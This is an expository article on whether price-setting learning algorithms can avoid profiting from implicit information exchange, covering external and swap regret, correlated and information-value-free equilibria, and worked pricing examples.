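# Whether learning algorithms can avoid passing information to one another

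## Background: learning algorithms that play against each other

Many sellers now let learning software set their prices. The software tries a price, records the profit, and over time moves toward the prices that have earned more. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing, according to a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The software is often simple. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that looks best on that curve, often without explicitly modeling their competitors.

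When two such sellers share a market and seller A cuts its price, seller B loses customers. B's program may contain no representation of A at all, but B's sales figures now reflect A's price cut, and B's next price depends on those figures. That price in turn affects A's sales. This is implicit information exchange, in which information passes between algorithms through their behaviour and its effect on payoffs, without any messages. Some such information passes whenever one firm's price affects another's sales. The harder question is whether the two programs can learn well without either of them profiting from it.

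The strongest argument that learning algorithms cannot avoid passing information to one another appeared in July 2026. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that when a fully optimising learner plays against an opponent from a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which the optimising learner profits from information in the opponent's behaviour. They concluded that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban the algorithms that find competitive prices.

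### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and what each player earns under every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for $T$ rounds, where $T$ is called the horizon. They choose their actions simultaneously in each round, and a choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability one third each.

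A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops the independence. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, explain it with an umpire, who draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution that both players know and then tells each player only that player's own half. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by departing from the umpire's instruction while the other obeys. Formally, a joint distribution $\tau$ qualifies if, for every player $i$, every action $x$ that the umpire might recommend and every alternative $x'$,

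$$\sum_{y}\tau(x,y)\,\bigl(u_i(x,y)-u_i(x',y)\bigr)\ge 0,$$

where $y$ runs over everything the others might do, $\tau(x,y)$ is the probability that the umpire draws $x$ for player $i$ and $y$ for the others, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test. It is the special case in which a player's own instruction reveals nothing about the other player's.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review article (Hartline, 2026), illustrates the difference with a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability, so they tie a third of the time and average −2 a round. An umpire can prevent ties by picking one of the six untied pairs of actions uniformly at random and telling each player only their own action. A player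 told "Paper" knows that the other was told Rock or Scissors with equal probability, so obeying averages 0, while switching to Rock averages −2.5 and switching to Scissors averages −3.5. Both players therefore obey and average 0. If one player ignored the umpire and always played the same action while the other obeyed, that player would average −2, so following the instructions gains 2 points a round.

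### External regret and swap regret

Learning algorithms usually come with a guarantee about regret, which is how much better some simple alternative policy would have done. Write $p^t$ for the probabilities with which the learner chooses its action in round $t$, and $r^t_a$ for what action $a$ would have paid in that round, given what everyone else did. External regret compares the learner with the best single fixed action:

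$$\text{External regret}=\max_{a'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t_{a'}-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p^t}\left[r^t_a\right].$$

Hartline and colleagues call the same quantity best-in-hindsight regret. Swap regret compares the learner with an edited version of its own play, in which a rule $\sigma$ replaces each action, wherever it occurred, with a chosen substitute:

$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p^t}\left[r^t_{\sigma(a)}\right]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p^t}\left[r^t_a\right].$$

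*Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, by Blum and Mansour, illustrates swap regret with a client's complaint about an investment program: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every action with a single action $a'$ is one of the permitted edits.

Six rounds of invented pricing data show how much the two can differ. The seller can charge 8, 10 or 12, and its rival charges a low price in three rounds and a high price in the other three.

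| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price | low | low | low | high | high | high |
| Profit from charging 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit from charging 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Profit from charging 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Price the seller charged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The seller earned 12 + 21 = 33. Charging 10 throughout would have earned 30, and either of the other prices 27, so external regret is (30 − 33)/6 = −0.5. The seller earned more than any fixed price would have, which was possible only because its price moved together with its rival's. Still, it would have earned 3 more by charging 12 whenever it charged 10. Replacing 8 with another price would not have helped, so swap regret is 3/6 = 0.5.

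If the seller fixes that mistake and charges 12 in the last three rounds, it earns 36. Its swap regret falls to zero, and its external regret falls further, to −1. The seller now gains more from the information because it optimises better. The impossibility theorem concerns how generally this happens.

### Algorithms with small regret

An obvious way to learn is to play whichever action has had the highest total payoff so far. This works terribly against an opponent who can predict the choice and give that action a payoff of zero. Hartline shows that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any deterministic rule to have an external regret of at least 1/2 per round, so a learning algorithm must randomise to guarantee less regret than that.

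Multiplicative Weights (also called Hedge or Exponential Weights) is the standard method. Each action starts with weight 1. After every round, the algorithm multiplies each action's weight by $(1+\varepsilon)^{r/h}$, where $r$ is the payoff the action gave or would have given, $h$ is the largest possible payoff and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. It then draws its next action with probability proportional to weight. In Hartline's small example, $\varepsilon=1$ and payoffs are 0 or 1, so an action's weight doubles whenever its payoff is 1. One action has payoff 1 in rounds one and two, and the other has payoff 1 in rounds three and four. The algorithm plays the action with payoff 1 with probability 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3 in the four rounds, so its expected total is 1.7. Playing either action in every round would give a total of 2.

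With $k$ actions, $T$ rounds and a learning rate of $\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, expected external regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, where $h$ is the largest payoff. For 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3 per cent of $h$, whatever the rival does. Regret that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows is called vanishing.

*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to achieve vanishing swap regret using algorithms with vanishing external regret. The learner runs a separate copy of an algorithm such as Multiplicative Weights for each action, and each copy handles the rounds in which the learner played that action. If every copy's external regret is below $r$, the learner's swap regret is below $kr$, where $k$ is the number of actions.

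All of this assumes full feedback, meaning that after each round the learner sees the payoff each of its own actions would have earned, but not what its rivals did or earned. Real sellers usually know less. A shop that charged 10 yesterday knows its sales at 10 and can only guess what it would have sold at 12. Seeing only the payoff of the action taken is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Learners usually handle it by dividing the observed payoff by the probability with which they chose that action, entering zero for all the others, and passing these estimates to a full-feedback algorithm. The estimates are right on average, provided the learner keeps trying every action occasionally. Multiplicative Weights is used as the full-feedback algorithm so often that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls it foundational.

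The missing data weaken the guarantee. For the same 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, the best guarantee that Hartline quotes for this kind of bandit algorithm is about 17 per cent of the largest payoff. Hartline and colleagues give their players full feedback, so their impossibility result does not depend on withholding data from the learners.

### When every player learns

A regret guarantee concerns one learner facing an arbitrary environment. When the environment consists of other learners, two classical results describe where play goes.

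Foster and Vohra had each player forecast the other's next action and choose the best response to the forecast. They required the forecasts to be calibrated. For example, across the rounds in which a player gave an action a 30 per cent chance, the opponent had to take that action about 30 per cent of the time. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies with which the combinations of actions occur approach the set of correlated equilibria. A player who randomises its forecasts can keep them calibrated whatever the opponent does.

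Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, obtained the same result without forecasts. In their procedure, regret-matching, a player who has just played action $j$ calculates how much higher its average payoff would have been had it played $k$ every time it played $j$. It switches to $k$ with probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise repeats $j$. If every player does this, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. They also proved a more general result that matters more here, that the record of play approaches this set if and only if every player's regrets of this kind vanish. Play among any algorithms with vanishing swap regret therefore converges to the set of correlated equilibria, however the algorithms work.

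The guarantee covers the record as a whole and implies little about any single round. For example, if two players in the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant take turns best-responding to each other's last move, starting from Rock against Scissors, they cycle through all six untied pairs forever. The long-run frequencies are still exactly those of the umpire who draws evenly from the six pairs, and each player averages 2 points a round, the same as under the umpire's instructions.

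Learners' play can become correlated without an umpire. Foster and Vohra write that "correlation arises because players are able to condition on previous plays," and Hart and Mas-Colell give the same reason for not expecting learners to reach a Nash equilibrium, since their common history works as a coordination device. Convergence to correlated equilibrium therefore does not rule out valuable information, and the classical theorems do not establish whether learners can avoid it.

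Algorithms with only vanishing external regret have a looser guarantee. Their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the umpire. The correlation can be strong here too. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two Multiplicative Weights bidders with equal values competing for two advertising slots. Neither bidder's bids converged, but the two bids were nearly identical at almost every moment. In the Nash equilibrium of that auction, the bids would be independent.

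### Why prices are the usual test case

Researchers mostly study these questions in markets where firms compete on price. One reason is that antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, and programs that arrived at high prices by trial and error would have made no such agreement. The other is that the standard model gives two exact prices to compare outcomes with.

In that model two firms sell similar products, and a customer may also buy nothing. Firm $i$ charges $p_i$ and sells to a share

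$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

of customers, where $a$ is the quality of the products, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ how different the two products are in customers' eyes. Profit is $(p_i-c)\,q_i$, with $c$ the cost per unit. A lower price wins customers gradually, where in the simplest textbook model it wins all of them at once.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price when the firms meet only once, and any price above it is supra-competitive. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that, with the values Calvano and colleagues chose ($a=2$, $c=1$, $\mu=1/4$, $a_0=0$), the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Because there are only two sellers and their products differ somewhat, even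 the competitive price is 47 per cent above cost.

Under these formulas, each firm earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and about 0.34 at the monopoly price. But if one firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and the other does not, the first earns 0.41 and its rival earns 0.20. Each firm therefore has an incentive to undercut, so the monopoly price is not stable if they play only one round. In a repeated game the rival can respond to a cut, which makes high prices possible again.

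The two benchmarks also provide a scale, on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

$$\frac{\bar p-p^{N}}{p^{M}-p^{N}},$$

with $\bar p$ the average price that the algorithms settle on, $p^N$ the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues use the same ratio with profits in place of prices. Where a market lands depends heavily on the learning rule. When Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ran Multiplicative Weights in this market, prices went to the competitive level. Q-learning, a method that also counts the future profits a price may lead to, settled well above it.

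## What counts as information exchange

Suppose two hotels on the same street set their room rates with learning software, and someone complains that the two programs exchange information. The complaint could mean at least five things:

- a message: one program sends the other a signal that does nothing except inform, such as "200 on Friday";
- statistical dependence: the two rates tend to move together, for whatever reason;
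- valuable information: a hotel earns more by varying its rate along with its rival's than it could with any fixed rate;
- disclosure: a hotel's rates allow an observer to work out a private fact, such as what it costs to clean a room;
- sharing of confidential data: both hotels upload their bookings to the same software company, whose program uses each hotel's bookings to advise the other.

Any of these can occur without some of the others. Two hotels that both charge more in August have dependent rates, even if neither has sent the other a message. If the software company pools their bookings and recommends the same rate every night of the year, the hotels share data, but their rates never vary and so cannot be correlated. The impossibility theorem of July 2026 is about valuable information. It is not a defense of pooling confidential data, which several laws restrict and which Hartline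 and colleagues themselves want regulators to examine more closely.

### What a learner's behaviour discloses

An observer can often infer a private fact from the way someone learns. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) showed how to infer what a click is worth to advertisers who bid for places beside search results. Each advertiser knows this value, but the search engine does not. The paper assumed only that each advertiser had small external regret, whereas earlier methods assumed that the bids formed a Nash equilibrium.

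Invented numbers show how the inference works. An advertiser's bids bought 100 clicks for $200 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have bought 120 clicks for $260, and a lower one 80 clicks for $150. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $3 to it, since otherwise the 20 extra clicks would have been worth more than the extra $60. A click is also worth at least $2.50, since otherwise the advertiser would have gained by giving up 20 clicks to save $50. If the observer allows for regret of up to $10 a week, the range widens to between $2 and $3.50. In general, an advertiser with value $v$ per click and regret of at most $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

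$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon$$

for every fixed bid $b'$, where $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$ are the extra clicks and the extra cost that $b'$ would have brought.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing that changed their bids often. They estimated that the advertisers typically bid about 60 per cent of what a click was worth to them. Nobody outside those firms knew the true values, so the accuracy of the estimates could not be checked. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on laboratory bidders whose values they had assigned. People in groups of five bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Half the groups used generalised second-price auctions, the kind Bing ran, in which an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place.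 In those auctions, the method's estimates were off by about 26 per cent, compared with 29 and 31 per cent for two methods that assume equilibrium. All three methods did much worse for the players with the lowest values, who tended to overbid.

Inferred values also help predict what bidders will do next. In data from a large search-advertising market, *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that regret-based methods predicted bids about as well as machine-learning methods when conditions stayed the same, and significantly better when conditions changed.

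This kind of disclosure mostly benefits whoever runs the market. The calculation requires knowing what other bids would have earned, which a search engine can work out because it sees every bid, but a rival hotel usually cannot. Hartline notes that when learners see only the payoff of the action they took, the observer also needs to know the probabilities with which they explore.

Disclosed information is also not necessarily valuable. In Nisan and Noti's second-price auctions, the bids of the 60 participants revealed roughly what a click was worth to them, but none of them had negative external regret, meaning that none earned more than the best fixed bid would have. The Bing data are less clear. For almost 30 per cent of the ads in an account, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was about zero or negative, but the method picks whichever value per click makes the regret smallest,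 so the advertiser's actual regret may have been higher.

### Valuable information

Hartline and colleagues define valuable information with a standard model from economics. A decision maker does not know the state of the world, but receives a signal that is correlated with it. The information is valuable if acting on the signal earns more than acting without it. In a game, they take the state to be the opponent's action and the signal to be the player's own action. With $\tau$ for the joint distribution of the two, the value of information to player $i$ is

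$$V_i(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tau}\left[u_i(a)\right]-\max_{a_i^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tau}\left[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\right].$$

The first term is what the player earned, and the second is what the best fixed action would have earned against the same behaviour by the opponent. This is external regret with the sign reversed.

The idea of calling a player's own action a signal, even though the player chooses it, goes back to Robert Aumann. In his 1974 article, the players receive signals from outside the game. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) retells one of his examples, in which a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether the draw was A, and the second only whether it was C. The players' best strategies then lead to payoffs of (7, 2) after A, (6, 6) after B and (2, 7) after C, so each averages 5. The best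 Nash equilibrium gives each of them only 14/3. If the first player ignored the device and always played the action meant for B and C, that player would average (6 + 6 + 2)/3, which is also 14/3, and no other fixed action does better. The signal therefore adds 1/3 to the first player's average payoff, and by symmetry to the second's.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, did without the device. He took the view of an outside observer, who assigns probabilities to the players' choices as to anything else unknown. Each player knows their own choice, which Aumann treated like any other private information. He proved that if the players start from the same probabilities, and each always maximises expected payoff given their information, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, an umpire who tells each player only their own action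 can reproduce any outcome that richer signals could support. A player's action therefore summarises whatever their information contributed to the outcome.

Learning algorithms have no shared prior probabilities, so Hartline and colleagues use the record of play instead. It is as if an umpire picked a past round at random and told each player only that player's own action in it. That action is a clue to which round was picked, and so to what the opponent did.

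A player may gain less from a signal than it could. When the seller in the six-round pricing example fixed its mistake, its gain from the signal doubled from 0.5 to 1, although the signal stayed the same. The most a signal can add always equals swap regret minus external regret, which in this example is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. For a player with no swap regret, this maximum equals $V_i$.

### A two-by-two example

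Hartline and colleagues give a small game that shows the difference between dependence and value.

| | Column plays $b_1$ | Column plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays $a_1$ | row earns 5, column earns 1 | both earn 0 |
| Row plays $a_2$ | both earn 4 | row earns 1, column earns 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_2)$, and one in which both players choose each action half the time and average 2.5.

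Suppose the players use a public coin to choose between $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$. Each player's payoff then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. A player who ignored the coin would average 2.5 with either fixed action, because the opponent plays each action half the time. The value of information is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for both players.

Suppose an umpire draws $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_1)$ or $(a_2,b_2)$ with equal probability and tells each player only their own action. The row player averages (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 10/3. Always playing $a_1$ would also average 10/3, because it earns 5 when the column player plays $b_1$, which happens two thirds of the time, and 0 otherwise. The column player also averages 10/3 and could match that by always playing $b_2$, so the value of information is zero for both players.

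The umpire's instructions still carry information. A row player who hears $a_1$ knows that the column player heard $b_1$, while one who hears $a_2$ knows only that $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally likely. But when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally likely, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same average payoff of 2.5, so the row player loses nothing by playing $a_1$ whatever the instruction.

However, if the row player always played $a_1$ while the column player kept obeying the umpire, the column player's average would fall from 10/3 to 2/3. $V_i$ measures only what a player gains from their own signal, so it can be zero even when correlation greatly affects what everyone earns. Here both players earn more than they do with the public coin, even though the coin's information is valuable.

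### Information-value-free equilibria

An information-value-free equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the value of information is zero for every player. The umpire's draw from three pairs is such an equilibrium, but the public coin is not.

Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free. A player's action is independent of the opponent's, and all the actions a player uses earn the same on average, so always playing any one of them would earn just as much. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has an information-value-free equilibrium. The two-by-two game shows that the sets of Nash, information-value-free and correlated equilibria differ. The umpire's draw is information-value-free but not a Nash equilibrium, and the public coin gives a correlated equilibrium that is not information-value-free.

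To compute one, Hartline and colleagues fix a pair of actions, $s$ for the row player and $t$ for the column player. They then look for a correlated equilibrium in which the row player earns no more than they would by always playing $s$, and the column player no more than they would by always playing $t$. These conditions are all linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. They repeat this for every pair, and at least one of the programs must have a solution. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each would require 225 programs, each with 225 unknown probabilities.

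A single linear program would not be enough because its solutions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two solutions is also a solution. The set of information-value-free equilibria is not convex. The public coin averages two Nash equilibria that each have an information value of zero, but the result has an information value of 0.5.

The two-by-two game is small enough to solve by hand. Write $p_{jk}$ for the probability of $(a_j,b_k)$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium when neither $p_{11}$ nor $p_{22}$ is smaller than $p_{12}$ or $p_{21}$. The values of information are

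$$V_{\text{row}}=\min(p_{11}-p_{12},\;p_{22}-p_{21}),\qquad V_{\text{column}}=\min(p_{11}-p_{21},\;p_{22}-p_{12}).$$

Setting both to zero leaves four line segments that meet at the mixed Nash equilibrium, where all four probabilities are 1/4. Their other ends are the two pure Nash equilibria, the umpire's draw described above, and the similar draw with $(a_1,b_2)$ in place of $(a_2,b_1)$. The correlated equilibria form a solid region around these segments, and only three points on the segments are Nash equilibria.

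Anyone who knows both players' payoffs can therefore find an information-value-free equilibrium quickly. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient general method exists for finding Nash equilibria. But learners see only their own payoffs, and the July 2026 theorem concerns whether they can reach an information-value-free equilibrium by playing.

### Exchange or tracking?

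Learning algorithms have no umpire and no public coin. In each round they act simultaneously, and given everything that has happened so far, each draws its action independently of the other. If $p^t$ and $q^t$ are their probabilities in round $t$, the joint distribution in that round is the product $p^t\times q^t$, which has no correlation in it. Correlation appears only in the average over rounds,

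$$\tau_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^t\times q^t,$$

because an average of independent distributions need not be independent.

Suppose that two players of the two-by-two game play $(a_1,b_1)$ for the first half of the rounds and $(a_2,b_2)$ for the second half. They play a Nash equilibrium in every round. But because both choose their actions by the round number, their record is the same as if they had used the public coin, and each has a value of information of 0.5.

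One could object that this is only tracking, in which each player adjusts to a change in the other's behaviour without exchanging anything. The objection has considerable merit, because $V_i$ depends only on how the payoffs of a player's actions changed, not on why. If three rainy days and three sunny ones replaced the rival's low and high prices in the six-round pricing example, with the same profits, the seller's value of information would be the same, even though nobody would say that the seller had exchanged information with the weather.

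$V_i$ also does not depend on whether the opponent responds. Suppose one learner's probabilities were recorded throughout a game and played back to a fresh copy of the other learner. With full feedback, the copy would see the same expected payoffs and choose the same probabilities as the original, so it would gain just as much from the information, even though the recording could not react to it. The gain also need not be mutual, because Hartline and colleagues measure how far play is from an information-value-free equilibrium by the largest violation among the players.

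One reason to call this an "exchange" is that a rival that learns, unlike the weather, changes its behaviour in response to payoffs that the first learner helped to cause. Aumann's framework also supports calling what the learner uses "information", because Aumann allowed the term to be "interpreted broadly, to include experience", and a learner's experience of a rival fits that description well.

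So "information" is the right word, but $V_i$ alone cannot establish an exchange, because it measures what a learner gains by adapting to a changing environment. Testing whether two learners influence each other would require changing one learner's behaviour and seeing whether the other's changes too. In most markets it would, since each firm's price affects the other's sales. It would change even when $V_i$ was zero for both firms, meaning that neither was earning more than some fixed price would have earned.

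### Algorithms that learn to signal

Algorithms can also learn to communicate in the ordinary sense, if they have a channel for it. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an algorithm that advises a decision maker. The algorithm receives a number between 0 and 1 and sends one of a fixed set of messages, which have no meaning at the start. The decision maker then picks a number, and both do better the closer that choice is to the true number. The algorithm uses Q-learning, which means it keeps an estimate of how well each message has worked for each number it might receive, and mostly sends the messages with the highest estimates. The decision maker knows how the algorithm currently chooses messages and responds as well as possible to each one.

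Messages that start out meaningless come to carry information. Suppose that, by chance, the algorithm sends one message slightly more often when the number is 0.8. The decision maker responds to that message with a slightly higher guess. This improves the payoff when the number is 0.8, so the algorithm sends the message even more often. With 21 possible numbers, any policy the algorithm settles on yields at least 98 per cent of the gain from telling the whole truth. All 1,000 simulations that began with meaningless messages ended at or above that level.

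When the algorithm is rewarded more for guesses above the truth, the meanings of its messages never settle. For each number in the lower part of the range, it learns to send the message that used to stand for a higher one. In simulations, the messages still carried enough information for both sides to do better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory, in which both are rational.

The measure of success here is again the value of information, meaning how much better the decision maker does with the message than without it. Calvano and his co-authors preferred it to measures of statistical dependence because a message can depend on what the algorithm sees without helping the decision maker, which is also true in the two-by-two game. For example, if the algorithm sent one message for the numbers 0 and 1 and another for everything in between, the decision maker's best guess would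 be 0.5 after either message, so the value of information would be zero.

An adviser and a decision maker are better placed to communicate than competing sellers are. The adviser knows something the decision maker does not, and usually benefits from conveying at least part of it. Its messages affect payoffs only through the decision maker's response, whereas a seller that used its prices to signal to a rival would gain or lose customers with every signal.

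## What counts as optimising and adapting

The impossibility theorem assumes that one learner optimises fully and the other adapts smoothly. Hartline and colleagues take optimising fully to mean that the learner's swap regret vanishes. Adapting smoothly means roughly that the learner abandons a slightly worse action gradually. Both assumptions matter, because some learners avoid valuable information by optimising less fully, and others by changing their behaviour abruptly.

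### Why vanishing external regret may not be enough

A seller with swap regret has failed to use a pattern in its own records, for example that it would have earned more by charging 12 each time it charged 10. Hartline and colleagues call learning "rationalizable" if it leaves no such pattern unused. The term follows Aumann, whose rational players always do as well as their information allows.

A more practical argument for this standard is that opponents can exploit learners with only vanishing external regret. Most of the evidence concerns mean-based algorithms, a class that Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced. Write $\sigma_{a,t}$ for the total that action $a$ would have earned through round $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever

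$$\sigma_{a,t}<\sigma_{b,t}-\gamma T$$

for some other action $b$, it plays $a$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. In other words, it rarely plays an action whose total is well behind the best. Multiplicative Weights is mean-based. The weakness of these algorithms is that an old lead takes a long time to wear off. An opponent can make an action pay well for half the game and then change its own behaviour, and the learner keeps playing that action until another total overtakes it.

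Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies from round to round. If the buyer always bid optimally, the seller could earn no more than by posting the best fixed price, which leaves the buyer some of the gains. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can take almost the item's full value by giving the item away in early rounds, which teaches the buyer to bid high, and charging high prices near the end. This requires an unusual auction in which bidding more than the item is worth can make sense. In more ordinary auctions, the seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by gradually lowering its minimum price, but cannot take everything. Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm for the buyer that limits the seller to what the best fixed price would earn. The algorithm resembles Blum and Mansour's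 method for making swap regret vanish.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to games in general. They compared an opponent's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy in advance and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn almost this much per round against any learner with vanishing external regret. Against some mean-based learners, it can earn more. In one of their games the Stackelberg value is 0, but an opponent that plays one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half averages about 1 per round.

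Vanishing swap regret prevents this. If swap regret is negligible, then any action $b$ the learner played was a best response to the opponent's average behaviour over the rounds in which the learner played $b$. The opponent could have announced that average behaviour as its strategy, so it earned no more than the Stackelberg value.

### Steering a rival to a higher price

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, showed how one seller can exploit this weakness to raise prices. In their example, sellers A and B have no costs, and in every round a single customer buys from one of them. Each seller can sensibly charge 1, 2 or 3. In the competitive equilibrium both charge 2, and A averages 1.23 per round and B 0.77. B uses a mean-based algorithm, and A takes advantage of this. B's average profits against the two prices that A will use are:

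| | A charges 1 | A charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B charges 1 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| B charges 2 | 0.300 | 1.230 |
| B charges 3 | just under 0.385 | 1.155 |

A charges 1 for the first part of the game and 3 for the rest, which is 10 per cent longer. With 1,000 rounds in the first part, and ignoring the short transitions, the manipulation works as follows:

1. While A charges 1, B's best total comes from charging 1, so B charges 1. After 1,000 rounds, B's totals for the three prices are 385, 300 and just under 385.
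2. A raises its price to 3. B's best response is now 2, but the total for 2 is 85 behind the total for 3 and gains only 0.075 on it per round. The total for 3 overtakes the total for 1 almost immediately, so B charges 3.
3. The total for 2 would need about 1,133 rounds to catch up, but the game ends after 1,100.

A earns 2,644.5 in total and B earns 1,655.5. They would have earned 2,583 and 1,617 in 2,100 rounds of the competitive equilibrium. Customers pay only slightly more, 2.05 on average instead of 2, because the low prices in the first part nearly offset the high prices in the second.

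Neither seller has external regret, since each would have earned the same by always charging 3, its best fixed price. But both have swap regret. B would have earned 82.5 more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3, and A would have earned 155 more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1. A regulator who checked only external regret would therefore miss the manipulation. A regulator who looked for valuable information would also miss it, because the value of information is external regret with the sign reversed, which is zero for both sellers.

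Even a seller with vanishing swap regret can end up charging high prices if its rival does not optimise. Suppose A tosses a fair coin each round to choose between charging 1 and 3. By the table above, B averages 0.59 from charging 1, 0.765 from charging 2 and slightly under 0.77 from charging 3, so a fully optimising B learns to charge 3. A then averages about 1.36, well above its equilibrium average of 1.23. However, A has large external regret, because always charging 3 against the same behaviour by B would have averaged 1.845. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues had independently found a market in which a seller with vanishing swap regret ends up with high prices. Discussing that result, Hartline and colleagues stress that competitive prices require vanishing swap regret from both sellers.

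Real learners often have only noisy estimates of their payoffs, which might make them harder to exploit. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines this possibility in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, if a learner's external regret vanishes, its opponent's gain per round must shrink toward zero, so the paper focuses on how fast the total gain can grow. If the opponent repeats one strategy, its total gain stays bounded under fairly general conditions. But an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can gain more without observing the noise, for example by alternating between two strategies to profit from the learner's adjustments. With a standard learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, the total gain over $T$ rounds can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as it can without noise.

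So noise alone is not a reliable defence. The result does not apply directly to pricing, because both sellers in a market can gain from high prices, and a manipulator's gain per round does not have to shrink.

### Learners that never beat the best fixed action

The main objection to requiring vanishing swap regret is that some standard algorithms meet the weaker requirement without ever profiting from information. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2021) credits Gofer and Mansour (2016) with proving that a large family of algorithms with a fixed learning rate never has negative external regret, whatever the payoffs. This family includes Multiplicative Weights, for which the proof is short.

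Write $R^t_a$ for the total that action $a$ would have earned through round $t$, and write the weight of action $a$ as $e^{\eta R^t_a}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $k$ actions, define

$$M_t=\frac1\eta\ln\left(\frac1k\sum_{a}e^{\eta R^t_a}\right).$$

This is a smoothed version of the largest total. It starts at zero and never exceeds the largest total. Since the algorithm plays each action with probability proportional to its weight, $M_t$ changes in round $t$ by

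$$M_t-M_{t-1}=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_a p^t_a\,e^{\eta r^t_a}\;\ge\;\sum_a p^t_a\,r^t_a.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the learner's average earnings in that round. Summing over all rounds shows that the learner earns at most $M_T$, which is at most what the best fixed action would have earned.

In other words, the algorithm reacts too late to profit from changes. It moves toward an action only after that action has paid well.

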